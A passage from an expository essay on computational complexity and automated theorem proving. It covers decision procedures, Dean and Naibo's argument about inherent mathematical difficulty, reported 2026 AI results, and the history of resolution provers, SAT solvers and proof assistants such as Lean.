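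If $M$ stops after a thousand steps, a thousand rounds of inference lead from $A$ to the conclusion, so the formula is valid. If $M$ runs forever, its run is an interpretation in which $A$ is true and the conclusion is false, so the formula is not valid. An algorithm that decides validity would therefore solve the halting problem.

The result covers nearly all of current mathematics, because that mathematics can be carried out in Gödel–Bernays set theory, which has finitely many axioms. A statement $\varphi$ follows from those axioms exactly when the formula "(all the axioms) $\to \varphi$" is valid. Hilbert and Ackermann knew that a decision method would apply this broadly, and called the decision problem the main problem of mathematical logic. G. H. Hardy thought in 1929 that no such method existed, and that this was lucky for mathematicians because such a method would put them out of work.

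### Decidable theories can still be hopeless in practice

Some interesting theories are decidable. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger gave an algorithm that decides every first-order statement about the integers that uses addition and order but not multiplication. Alfred Tarski later did the same for the real numbers with both addition and multiplication, which covers Euclidean geometry once points are written as coordinates. Both methods remove quantifiers one at a time. Over the integers, $\exists x\,(x + x = y)$ becomes "$y$ is divisible by 2". Over the reals, $\exists x\,(x^2 + bx + c = 0)$ becomes $b^2 - 4c \geq 0$. When no quantifiers remain, a sentence is a claim about particular numbers, which a machine can check by calculation.

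Programmers tried Presburger's algorithm on early computers in the 1950s and found that it failed on very simple formulas. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin explained why in 1974. In the form in which Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, give the theorem, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that for every algorithm that decides Presburger arithmetic, and for every sufficiently large $n$, some sentence of length $n$ costs the algorithm more than

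$$2^{2^{cn}}$$

steps. Suppose for illustration that $c$ were 0.1. A sentence of 100 symbols could then require $2^{1024}$ steps, or about $10^{308}$. Fischer and Rabin also showed that some true sentences have no shorter proofs than this, in any axiom system whose axioms are easy to recognise, so a lucky guess would not help. For the real numbers their lower bound is $2^{cn}$, which is smaller but still exponential.

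Rabin generalized from the theorem in a lecture that year on theoretical impediments to AI. He suspected that short sentences would very often, perhaps almost always, be impossible to prove in practice. But the theorem guarantees only one hard sentence at each length, and Fischer and Rabin had constructed those sentences specially to describe long computations.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

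In March 1956 Gödel wrote to von Neumann asking how hard it is to determine whether a formula $F$ has a proof of length $n$, counted in symbols. This question is closer to a mathematician's situation than the decision problem is. A machine can always answer it, because there are only finitely many strings to try, but the number of steps needed to try them all grows exponentially with $n$. Let $\varphi(n)$ be the number of steps that the best possible machine needs in the worst case. Gödel asked whether $\varphi(n)$ might grow only like $kn$ or $kn^2$.

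If so, Gödel wrote, a machine could replace all of the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions except the choice of axioms. One would pick $n$ so large that if the machine found nothing, further thought about the problem would be pointless. He considered such slow growth quite possible. No reply from von Neumann is known.

Computer scientists rediscovered the question in the 1970s as P versus NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems in which every yes answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check within such a bound. Gödel's problem is in NP because a proof of at most $n$ symbols is such a certificate. It is also NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. If P = NP, then one could efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal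 proof is not too long (Fortnow 2026, *Another Step Towards Optiland*). P versus NP is one of the seven problems for which the Clay Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and complexity theorists joked that a proof of P = NP was worth seven million because it would solve the other six.

If P = NP, a machine could find every short proof efficiently, but it can find many of them even if P and NP differ, as most complexity theorists believe. The question is still open. In 2022, Fortnow thought it a distant dream that an AI system could fill in the details of his informal proofs. He now writes that he failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves.

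### Dean and Naibo's argument

Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo, philosophers at Warwick and Paris 1, use these theorems to argue that AI will not make open problems easy. They present their "basic argument" as an update of Rabin's. In outline:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and its difficulty corresponds to the difficulty of deciding, for a statement $\varphi$ and accepted axioms $\Gamma$, whether $\Gamma$ proves $\varphi$.
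2. For most relevant choices of $\Gamma$, this decision problem has high computational complexity.
3. A problem of high complexity is inherently difficult to decide in the general case with any hardware that we can build and use.

They conclude that settling significant open questions will remain inherently difficult, whatever happens in computing.

Dean and Naibo defend the correspondence in premise 1 against several objections. One is that mathematicians want truth, not derivability from axioms. They reply that truth in arithmetic is much harder to decide than provability, so anyone who raises this objection should find their conclusion even more plausible. Another objection is that mathematicians look for natural-language proofs, which are easier to find than formal ones. Dean and Naibo grant this, but hold that the hard part is usually finding the idea, and that turning the result into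 a formal proof is comparatively routine. Their wording has become more cautious, though. In 2024 they wrote that the complexity of the decision problem "accurately measured" the difficulty of discovery. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, a later guest post for the newsletter *Silicon Reckoner*, they write that it approximates that difficulty.

For premise 2, they cite the theorems above. Where those don't apply, they cite the NP-completeness of SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula of propositional logic can be made true. For premise 3, they consider whether neural networks might escape the limits because they do so much in parallel. They answer, correctly, it seems, that any real chip multiplies matrices of a fixed size, which speeds up the computation by a constant factor but leaves its growth exponential.

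They then add evidence from what computers had achieved. The successes, they observe, came mostly from brute-force search and concerned $\Sigma_1$ statements, which have the simple form "there is a number $n$ with property $P$", where an algorithm can check $P$ for any given number. If such a statement is true, trying $0, 1, 2, \dots$ will eventually confirm it. Two of their three examples are the Robbins problem in algebra, which a theorem prover settled in 1996, and a colouring problem about Pythagorean triples, which a SAT solver settled in 2016. Most famous problems of number theory are at least $\Pi_1$, the form "every number $n$ has property $P$", with $P$ again checkable. A search can refute a false $\Pi_1$ statement by finding a counterexample, but it cannot confirm a true one, because there are always more numbers to check.

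In their remaining case, DeepMind's program FunSearch used a language model to find a larger cap set. A cap set is a collection of vectors, with entries 0, 1 and 2, in which no three vectors form an arithmetic progression. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 members until FunSearch found one with 512. The language model writes short programs that rank the vectors, a simple procedure adds vectors to the set in that order, and the best-scoring programs go back to the model as examples. The search took about 2.5 million rounds.

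### From arbitrary statements to the ones mathematicians care about

Premises 2 and 3 are about the general case, and the conclusion is about significant open questions. Everything depends on the step between them.

Only an infinite set of questions can be undecidable. For any finite list of yes-or-no questions, there is a program that simply stores the right answers, even if nobody knows which program that is. The Millennium Problems are a finite list, and so are all the conjectures anyone has ever written down, so the theorem of Church and Turing doesn't settle whether any one of them is hard. Lower bounds like Fischer and Rabin's are more relevant because they apply to sentences of a definite length, but they guarantee only that some sentence of each length is hard.

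Dean and Naibo call this difficulty an issue "of considerable import". They note that hard problems often contain easy parts. Mathematicians had a quick test for whether a number of the form $2^m - 1$ is prime long before they had a fast general test, and SAT becomes easy if every clause has at most two literals. The questions that mathematicians choose might likewise be easier than average, or they might be harder. Dean and Naibo know of no systematic account of this, and without one the argument lacks a step it needs. There is some reason to expect the chosen questions to be easier, because mathematicians prefer conjectures that connect to existing theory and seem approachable, and they rarely publish sentences built to encode a long computation. But this is only a plausibility argument, and the continuum hypothesis is a reason not to rely on it too much.

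A logician who commented on the summary raised a different objection. Even if proof search is inherently hard, it is hard for people too, and they still prove theorems, so a machine might prove them much faster. Dean and Naibo themselves say that the task is difficult for computers for essentially the same reason as for humans, so the argument gives no reason to expect machines to stay behind. A machine that overtook mathematicians would greatly change the practice of mathematics, even while open problems remained hard for both.

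The results of 2026 are fairly consistent with the view that some problems are inherently difficult. In October, OpenAI released AI solutions to 372 major open problems. Fortnow (2026) pointed out in *Open No More* that the system had solved under 10% of the problems it tried, though mathematicians had solved none of those problems.

The observations about brute force and logical form have held up less well. FunSearch tried millions of programs, whereas the cap-set problem has more than $10^{1975}$ candidate sets. Dean and Naibo still count this as brute force, because the model's training had nothing to do with cap sets and the method was not tailored to them. Even this very loose use of the term would not cover a model that was trained on most of the mathematical literature and uses the relevant parts of it.

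Logical form matters less than it seems to. Dean and Naibo concede that even if $\varphi$ begins with "for all", the statement "$\varphi$ has a proof from $\Gamma$" begins with "there is", so a machine that searches for proofs instead of numbers can confirm both kinds of statement. The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even is a "for all" statement, and Lean's search command proves it without trying any numbers. Dean and Naibo therefore accept that nothing in principle rules out an automated solution of a Millennium-style problem "tomorrow".

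The Riemann hypothesis is one of their own examples of a problem beyond $\Sigma_1$. Turing showed that it is equivalent to a statement of the form "for all $n$ there is an $m$", and Georg Kreisel improved this to a plain "for all $n$". Jeffrey Lagarias later found an elementary version. Let $\sigma(n)$ be the sum of the divisors of $n$ and $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if

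$$\sigma(n) \leq H_n + e^{H_n} \ln H_n \quad \text{for every } n \geq 1.$$

For $n = 12$ the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. A computer can test any number this way, but it could go on forever without proving the hypothesis. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. This is not a pure case of automated discovery, because an expert guided the approach for much of the way, but it is still hard to describe as brute force.

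Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, doubts that the line between counterexamples and general theorems was ever sharp. In May 2026, OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Gasarch suggested at the time that this might remain a rare event, because the result was a counterexample and needed only known mathematics. By September he had dropped the idea, because the disproof required infinitely many counterexamples, which is close to proving a "for all" statement, and because he suspects that 99% of all theorems use only known mathematics.

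Dean and Naibo's statements of the argument all predate these results. In their 2024 abstract, they gave brute force and low logical complexity as the reasons automated successes did not count against their argument. In the abstract of the published version, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2025), they treat the status of brute force as an open question and limit themselves to the results "obtained thus far". They had condensed the argument in August 2025 in *On open questions, artificial intelligence, and mathematical difficulty*. In their newsletter summary, they promise a sequel on AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and newer benchmarks, and end by taking comfort that no headline had yet announced an automated proof of a significant open question.

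### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls

Dean and Naibo also relied on SAT being hard. They wrote that nobody knew a method with a better than exponential worst case, which was correct in 2024. The usual test case is 3-SAT, where the formula is a conjunction of clauses with three members each, such as $(p \lor q \lor \lnot r) \land (\lnot p \lor r \lor s)$. With $n$ variables, there are $2^n$ assignments to try. Better algorithms had reduced the time to $2^{cn}$ for smaller and smaller $c$. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit to this improvement, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH): for some fixed $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least $2^{cn}$. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, which only requires that no algorithm for 3-SAT runs in polynomial time.

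OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted it. As Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, report, the new algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length and even counts the satisfying assignments. With $m$ clauses its running time is

$$(n + m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

where $O$ hides constant factors. The fraction $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for every $c > 0$, and that contradicts ETH. A proof in Lean establishes a slightly weaker bound that is still sufficient. A day later came a separate refutation from Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which an internal Claude model had discovered and which also has a Lean formalisation. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

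The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant ignored, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and still about 0.13 for $2^{10000}$ variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm tries all the assignments on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. For comparison, the observable universe has fewer than $2^{270}$ atoms. Szeider also read the theorem's Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result.

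So no SAT problem that anyone will ever solve has become easier. But the conclusions of many theorems that began "if ETH is true" have lost their support, though they may still be true. One of them was that no algorithm can find a group of $k$ mutually connected points in a network of $n$ points substantially faster than by trying all groups of that size, which takes time about $n^k$. The algorithm also gives no faster method for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Speeding up all of NP this way would require solving 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$, and the new algorithm is far slower than that.

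Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that the algorithm yields a general method for replacing lucky guesses with systematic search in slightly less than the usual exponential time. If a standard machine can check proofs of length $n$ in time proportional to $n$, it could then also search for them in slightly less than exponential time. In his letter, Gödel had asked about much shorter search times, $kn$ or $kn^2$.

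The refutation matters more for how far to trust beliefs about hardness. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) includes a two-year-old draft in which Gasarch listed the reasons for believing ETH and two similar assumptions, one about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and one about shortest routes in a network. The reasons were that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, and that Gasarch himself believed the assumptions. Anthropic's models narrowly broke the other two assumptions in the same month, lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. Gasarch's proposed replacement for ETH, that for some $c$ between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^c}$, rests on the same kind of evidence.

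The damage to premise 2 of Dean and Naibo's argument is limited. Undecidability and the Fischer–Rabin bounds are theorems, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't affect them. SAT is still NP-complete, and P versus NP is still open. The damage to their observation about logical form is greater, because once the algorithm is given, its correctness is a "for all" statement (it gives the right count for every formula within the stated time), and in Anthropic's case a model discovered the result. Fortnow has stopped predicting what AI will prove next, but he still believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

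## Proof search and proof checking before machine learning

In 1954 the logician Martin Davis programmed Presburger's decision method on the vacuum-tube computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Davis (2001) recalled in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* that the program's "great triumph" was a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Over the next sixty years, some researchers wrote programs to search for proofs, while others wrote programs to check proofs people had found.

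### Imitating mathematicians or using logic

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wanted to model how people find proofs. Their Logic Theorist (1956) proved theorems from the propositional part of *Principia Mathematica* by working backward. It looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would yield the desired theorem by detachment, then made the missing premise its new goal. The program proved 38 of the book's first 52 theorems. Newell, Shaw and Simon contrasted it with blind search through all possible proofs, which they called the British Museum algorithm. Blind search would have needed thousands of years to prove some of the 52.

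The logician Hao Wang thought this was a poor comparison, because logicians had much better algorithms. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), he reported that his program had proved over 200 propositional theorems from *Principia* in under three minutes, not counting input and output. The Logic Theorist had taken 12 minutes to prove one of them, $\lnot(P \lor Q) \to \lnot P$. Wang's program proved it in about three seconds, though on a different computer.

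Wang used a calculus that goes back to Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen, in which no step of a proof is more complex than its conclusion. Hilbert and Ackermann's calculus lacks this property. Its rule of detachment derives $B$ from $A$ and $A \to B$, where $A$ can be any formula, and their proof of $X \to X$ goes from $X$ to the longer formula $X \lor X$ and back. Wang's program only had to break the goal into simpler goals. To show $\lnot P$ from $\lnot(P \lor Q)$, it is enough to show $P \lor Q$ from $P$, and for that it is enough to show at least one of $P$ and $Q$ from $P$. Since $P$ is now both the assumption and one of the formulas to be shown, the proof is finished.

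Wang later extended the method to all of the roughly 400 theorems of pure logic in *Principia*, including those with quantifiers, which was possible because they all fall into a simple decidable class. He concluded that the theorems people prove use only a small part of what a theory can express. This is some evidence on whether the questions mathematicians choose are easier than the worst case, which is the step missing from Dean and Naibo's argument. But these theorems were elementary laws of logic, so they are weak evidence about open problems.

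Herbert Gelernter's geometry program (1959) worked backwards from the goal, like the Logic Theorist, but also had a diagram, stored as coordinates for the points. It guided its search by which segments and angles looked equal in the diagram, though it still had to prove each equality from the axioms. The difficult part of many geometry proofs is introducing a new point or line. In 1957, after discussions with Gelernter, the logician Abraham Robinson pointed out that these auxiliary constructions are a special case of the terms that a proof by Herbrand's method has to find.

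### Herbrand's theorem and a resolution refutation

Herbrand's theorem, from his thesis of 1930, connects first-order logic with propositional logic. To prove a theorem, we assume the axioms and the denial of the theorem and look for a contradiction. We replace each "there is" with a function symbol, so that "for every $x$ there is a larger $y$" becomes "$g(x)$ is larger than $x$". The remaining variables all mean "for every", and we can write everything as clauses. Herbrand's theorem is that the clauses contradict each other if and only if finitely many of their instances do, where an instance replaces the variables with concrete terms such as $g(g(0))$. The instances have no variables, so a program can treat them as propositional formulas and test them for a contradiction.

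The first programs of this kind generated instances without guidance and proved only the simplest theorems. In 1958 Davis and Hilary Putnam thought the propositional test was the bottleneck and designed a faster one. It worked very well, but the programs still failed because nearly all the instances they generated were irrelevant. Modern SAT solvers developed from this test.

J. Alan Robinson's resolution rule avoids choosing instances in advance. Suppose one clause contains $A$, another contains $\lnot B$, and some substitution for the variables makes $A$ and $B$ identical. We may then delete $A$ and $\lnot B$, join what is left of the two clauses and apply the substitution. An algorithm called unification finds the most general such substitution, which fixes no more than the match requires.

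For example, let $E(x)$ mean that $x$ is even and let $f(x)$ stand for $x + 2$. We prove that 4 is even by deriving a contradiction from two axioms and the assumption that 4 is not even.

| Line | Clause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $E(0)$ | Axiom: 0 is even |
| 2 | $\lnot E(x) \lor E(f(x))$ | Axiom: if $x$ is even, so is $x + 2$ |
| 3 | $\lnot E(f(f(0)))$ | Denial: 4 is not even |
| 4 | $\lnot E(f(0))$ | Lines 3 and 2, with $f(0)$ for $x$ |
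| 5 | $\lnot E(0)$ | Lines 4 and 2, with $0$ for $x$ |
| 6 | the empty clause | Lines 5 and 1 |

The empty clause has no members, so nothing can make it true. The first three lines therefore contradict each other. Resolution is complete for first-order logic, which means that if a set of clauses is contradictory, some sequence of resolution steps ends in the empty clause.

Logicians had traditionally kept each rule of inference simple enough for a person to see at a glance that a step is correct. In *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965), Robinson argued that a computer can use more complicated rules, as long as they are sound and a program can check whether a step follows them. In one of his examples, an operation is associative and the equations $x \cdot a = b$ and $a \cdot y = b$ always have solutions. Three resolution steps prove that there is a right identity,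 an element $e$ with $a \cdot e = a$ for every $a$, but few people could check those steps in their heads.

### The combinatorial explosion

The table shows only the useful steps. A program that resolves every clause with every other also derives, for example, that 2 is even, that 6 is even, and that $x + 4$ is even if $x$ is. From lines 1 and 2 alone, it has $2^{n+1}$ clauses after $n$ rounds. After twenty rounds, that is over two million true clauses, almost none of them useful.

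The number of possible step sequences grows exponentially with proof length, a problem known as the combinatorial explosion. If $b$ steps are possible at every point, there are $b^d$ sequences of $d$ steps, so with ten choices a twenty-step proof is one of $10^{20}$ sequences. Unification reduces $b$ considerably, but the growth is still exponential. Davis notes that resolution on its own could easily produce many thousands of clauses without reaching a proof.

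Researchers responded with rules about which clauses to resolve. The set-of-support strategy of 1965 requires at least one of the two clauses to descend from the denial of the conclusion. In the example, this leaves exactly the three steps in the table. On harder problems, many irrelevant steps also descend from the denial, and programmers spent decades adjusting their provers' settings by hand.

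### What search achieved

Search did best on problems that need only a very small language. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "or", written $x + y$, and "not", written $n(x)$. In 1933 Edward Huntington gave three axioms for it: the order of a sum does not matter, the grouping does not matter, and

$$n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.$$

Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third:

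$$n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.$$

Neither of them could prove it, and Alfred Tarski and his students later tried without success. Around 1980 Steve Winker showed by hand, using ideas from computer searches, that it was enough to find two elements $C$ and $D$ with $n(C + D) = n(C)$. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP at Argonne National Laboratory solved the problem by deriving a contradiction from Robbins's equation and the assumption that no such elements exist. The successful run took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory. A second program then rebuilt the proof in full detail for a separate checker to verify.

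SAT solvers work in an even smaller language, propositional logic. Ronald Graham had offered \$100 for an answer to the question whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no solution of $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ has all three numbers in the same colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7824 and impossible for those up to 7825. They used one variable per number, true for red and false for blue, and two clauses for each triple. For 3, 4 and 5 these are

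$$(x_3 \lor x_4 \lor x_5) \land (\lnot x_3 \lor \lnot x_4 \lor \lnot x_5).$$

There are more than $10^{2355}$ ways to colour 7825 numbers with two colours. Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases, chosen so that each would have a short refutation, and solved them in about two days on 800 processor cores.

A program can check a valid colouring of the first 7824 numbers in a second, but the proof that the first 7825 have no valid colouring takes up almost 200 terabytes. The proof is a list of clauses, each of which the solver may add without making a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, and it ends with the empty clause. Later in 2016, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* described a second verification, with a checker that had itself been proved correct. Recreating the proof took 508 days of processor time and the final check took 2608, about five times as long.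 Checking is fast relative to the length of a proof, but this proof is so long that checking it still took years of processor time. Heule and colleagues call such proofs "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, and no one has learned from this one why the limit is 7825.

### Programs that check

Robin Milner wrote an automatic prover in Swansea and said it left him "shattered with the difficulty of doing anything interesting in that direction". Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, in *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, attribute the rise of proof assistants largely to such disappointments. By the late 1960s automatic provers had stopped improving quickly, and it seemed more promising to let a person supply the ideas and a machine check them.

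N. G. de Bruijn, a mathematician in Eindhoven, developed Automath in 1967 and 1968, partly inspired by a complicated proof he had checked by hand. Automath already treated proofs as typed objects, as Lean does. A proof of "if $p$ then $q$" is a function that turns any proof of $p$ into a proof of $q$. The statement $X \to X$, which takes five lines to prove in the calculus of 1928, is then proved by the function that returns its input, written `fun h => h` in Lean. De Bruijn's student Jutting used Automath to formalise all of Edmund Landau's textbook *Grundlagen*, which constructs the number systems.

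The Polish topologist Andrzej Trybulec wanted a formal language that mathematicians could read like their own papers. He proposed his system, Mizar, in 1973, and its proofs use words such as "assume", "consider" and "thus". In 1975 he suggested that similar languages might let machines check reasoning in law and medicine. By 2014 Mizar's library had grown to about 1200 articles, all on mathematics.

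Milner found a way to make a proof assistant both programmable and safe. His first checker, Stanford LCF, stored every proof until the memory was full, and users could not add their own commands. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, he and his colleagues created the programming language ML, with a type `thm` for theorems. Only a few functions, one for each axiom or basic rule of the logic, can produce an object of this type. For example, the function for detachment takes the theorems $A \to B$ and $A$ and returns the theorem $B$. Users can write programs of any complexity on top of these functions. A program with a bug may crash or prove an unintended theorem, but it cannot produce a false one if the basic functions are correct, because ML rejects any other way of making a `thm`. The type also guarantees that every proof step took place, so the system no longer has to store proofs.

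This design led to the HOL family of provers, including HOL Light, and to Isabelle. Gérard Huet and Thierry Coquand began Coq (now Rocq) in France in 1984. Coq keeps proofs as objects, as Automath does, and since 1989 has also had LCF-style tactics. Lean followed in 2013 and also combines proof objects with tactics.

Demand from outside mathematics helped these systems mature. In 1994 a division error in Intel's Pentium chip led to a recall that cost the company nearly half a billion dollars. According to *50 years of proof assistants*, John Harrison, a Cambridge student, then chose to verify floating-point arithmetic for his doctorate. To do this he had to formalise the real numbers and a good deal of analysis, which mathematicians could also use.

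### Formalising by hand

Some of the first major theorems that people formalised had published proofs that were hard to trust. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check more cases than anyone could read through. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, describes the dispute that followed over whether a proof may certify a theorem without making clear why it holds. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq in 2005, which removed the doubt about correctness but did not make it clearer why the theorem holds. In 2012 he and a team finished formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups with an odd number of elements.

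The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales proved it with the help of long computations, then led the project to formalise his proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formalisation took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. The team already knew the argument when they started, and wrote roughly a hundred lines per person per working day.

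Dean and Naibo regard formalizing a finished proof as comparatively routine. It may need few new ideas, but it took so much work that hardly any mathematician could do it for an ordinary paper.

### How Lean relates to the calculus of 1928

Lean's logic is a version of the calculus of inductive constructions, a type theory, rather than Hilbert and Ackermann's first-order logic. Russell introduced types in 1903 to block his paradox. Hales explains that type theory makes the paradoxical set a syntax error, whereas the axioms of set theory prevent anyone from forming it. In the 1980s, Coquand and Huet combined later type theories in their calculus of constructions. Christine Paulin helped add inductive types, which define a kind of object by listing the ways to build it.

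| | First-order calculus of 1928 | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the quantifiers | Individuals in a single domain | Objects of any type, including functions, properties and types |
| Propositions | Formulas, separate from the individuals | Types, whose objects are their proofs |
| Getting $B$ from $A \to B$ and $A$ | The rule of detachment | Applying a function to its argument |
| Induction on natural numbers | Extra axioms, one for each formula | One principle for all properties, which comes with the definition of the numbers |
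| $2 + 2 = 4$ | A derivation from axioms for arithmetic | The kernel can calculate both sides |

Lean's rules differ from those of Hilbert's school, but Lean keeps the school's idea of a proof as a finite object that can be checked by fixed rules, whatever its symbols mean.

Most mathematicians regard set theory as their foundation, so they need to know whether a theorem proved in Lean also holds in set theory. In 1997 Benjamin Werner gave translations between sets and types in both directions. To get from sets to types, he represented a set as a tree with one branch for each member, where each branch is again such a tree. The empty set is a tree without branches. Two trees represent the same set if every branch of each tree represents the same set as some branch of the other. In the opposite direction, types become sets and functions become functions between sets. Besides the standard axioms,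 ZFC, this requires strongly inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Mario Carneiro later constructed a set-theoretic model of this kind for Lean.

These translations show that Lean is consistent if and only if ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. This does not yet mean that the two prove the same theorems. If ZFC is consistent, for example, it remains so when we add the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", but no one should believe everything the enlarged system proves. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, closed this gap for second-order arithmetic, the language that can speak about all natural numbers and all sets of them. A sentence $\varphi$ of this language has a standard translation $\varphi_Z$ into set theory and another, $\varphi_C$, into Lean. Their theorem is

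$$\mathrm{ZFC}_\infty \vdash \varphi_Z \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \text{Lean} \vdash \varphi_C,$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves" and $\mathrm{ZFC}_\infty$ is ZFC with the inaccessible cardinals. The twin prime conjecture is such a sentence, and so is the Riemann hypothesis in Kreisel's form. The theorem does not cover statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers.

Lean can also describe a first-order calculus in Hilbert's style and prove theorems about it. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) does this in about 2000 lines. Assuming only the law of excluded middle, it proves that no derivation from the axioms of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, ends in a contradiction. Hilbert wanted such consistency proofs to use methods weaker than the system they were about. Carneiro's methods are stronger than ZF, as Gödel's second theorem requires, so his proof would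 not reassure anyone who seriously doubted ZF.

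## AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, where a learned model guides a symbolic search

Proof assistants made checking reliable, but the number of possible proofs to search still grows exponentially with proof length. If 20 tactics look plausible at every point and a proof takes eight of them, there are $20^8$ sequences to try, about 26 billion. If a trained model always ranks the right tactic among its top two, only $2^8 = 256$ sequences remain.

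If the top two contain the right tactic only nine times out of ten, the right sequence survives all eight cuts with probability $0.9^8$, about 43%. Keeping the top four is safer but leaves 65,536 sequences. A good prover therefore searches mostly among the likely steps but still tries some of the others, instead of discarding everything below a fixed rank.

### Policy, value and tree search

A policy takes the current goal and gives each possible next step a probability. A language model trained on formal proofs is already a policy, with the goal as its prompt and the tactic as its answer. A value function estimates how promising a goal is, for example by predicting how many more steps its proof will need. In the proof about even numbers, a policy may well give a high probability to the wrong step `use s`, but a good value function will give a low rating to the goal that step leaves, because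 earlier searches rarely proved goals of that kind.

Tree search combines the two. The program stores the goals it has reached as a tree with the theorem at the root. In each round it follows a path down the tree, tries new tactics at the end and passes the value of the resulting goal back up the path. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, chooses its path with a formula that carries over to proofs. At a goal $g$, the search follows the tactic $t$ with the highest

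$$Q(g,t) + c\,P(t \mid g)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(g)}}{1 + N(g,t)}.$$

Here $P$ is the policy's probability, $Q$ is the average value found below $t$ so far, $N$ counts visits, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. Take $c = 1$ and a goal with 16 visits. A candidate with $P = 0.6$, 14 visits and an average value of 0.2 scores 0.36. A second candidate with $P = 0.1$, one visit and an average value of 0.3 scores 0.5, so the search tries the second candidate again.

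In a proof, unlike in a board game, one move can leave several positions, all of which have to be won. Induction, for example, leaves a base case and an inductive step. If each takes four of the eight steps, a program that searches them separately has $2 \times 20^4 = 320{,}000$ sequences to try rather than 26 billion. The tree then has "or" nodes, where one successful tactic is enough, and "and" nodes, where every goal needs a proof. The goals can't always be separated. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) gives the example of proving $2 \leq 5$ through an intermediate number $m$, which leaves the goals $2 \leq m$ and $m \leq 5$. Choosing $m = 7$ makes the first goal true and the second false, so the program has to treat them together.

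### From premise selection to HyperTree Proof Search

The first neural networks in this field only predicted which earlier theorems a new proof would need, a task called premise selection. In 2016, researchers at Google and in Prague trained such networks on the Mizar library and gave the top-ranked theorems to a conventional prover. This reduced the number of choices at each step without changing how the prover searched. In the same year, a system called Holophrasm used networks inside an and-or tree search, both to propose steps and to predict whether they would lead to a proof.

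OpenAI's GPT-f (2020) replaced such specialised networks with a language model that writes each proof step as text. It worked in Metamath, a proof language whose only real rule is substitution into earlier statements, so the model had to write out the expressions to substitute. GPT-f proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems held back from training. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) reached 65.4% with a search modelled on AlphaZero's. Further training on the system's own searches for proofs of the remaining theorems raised the figure to 82.6%. Because the system had trained on those statements, the higher figure does not measure its skill on unseen theorems. But it had not been given their proofs, so the result showed that a prover can learn from statements alone.

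### How AlphaGeometry proves a theorem

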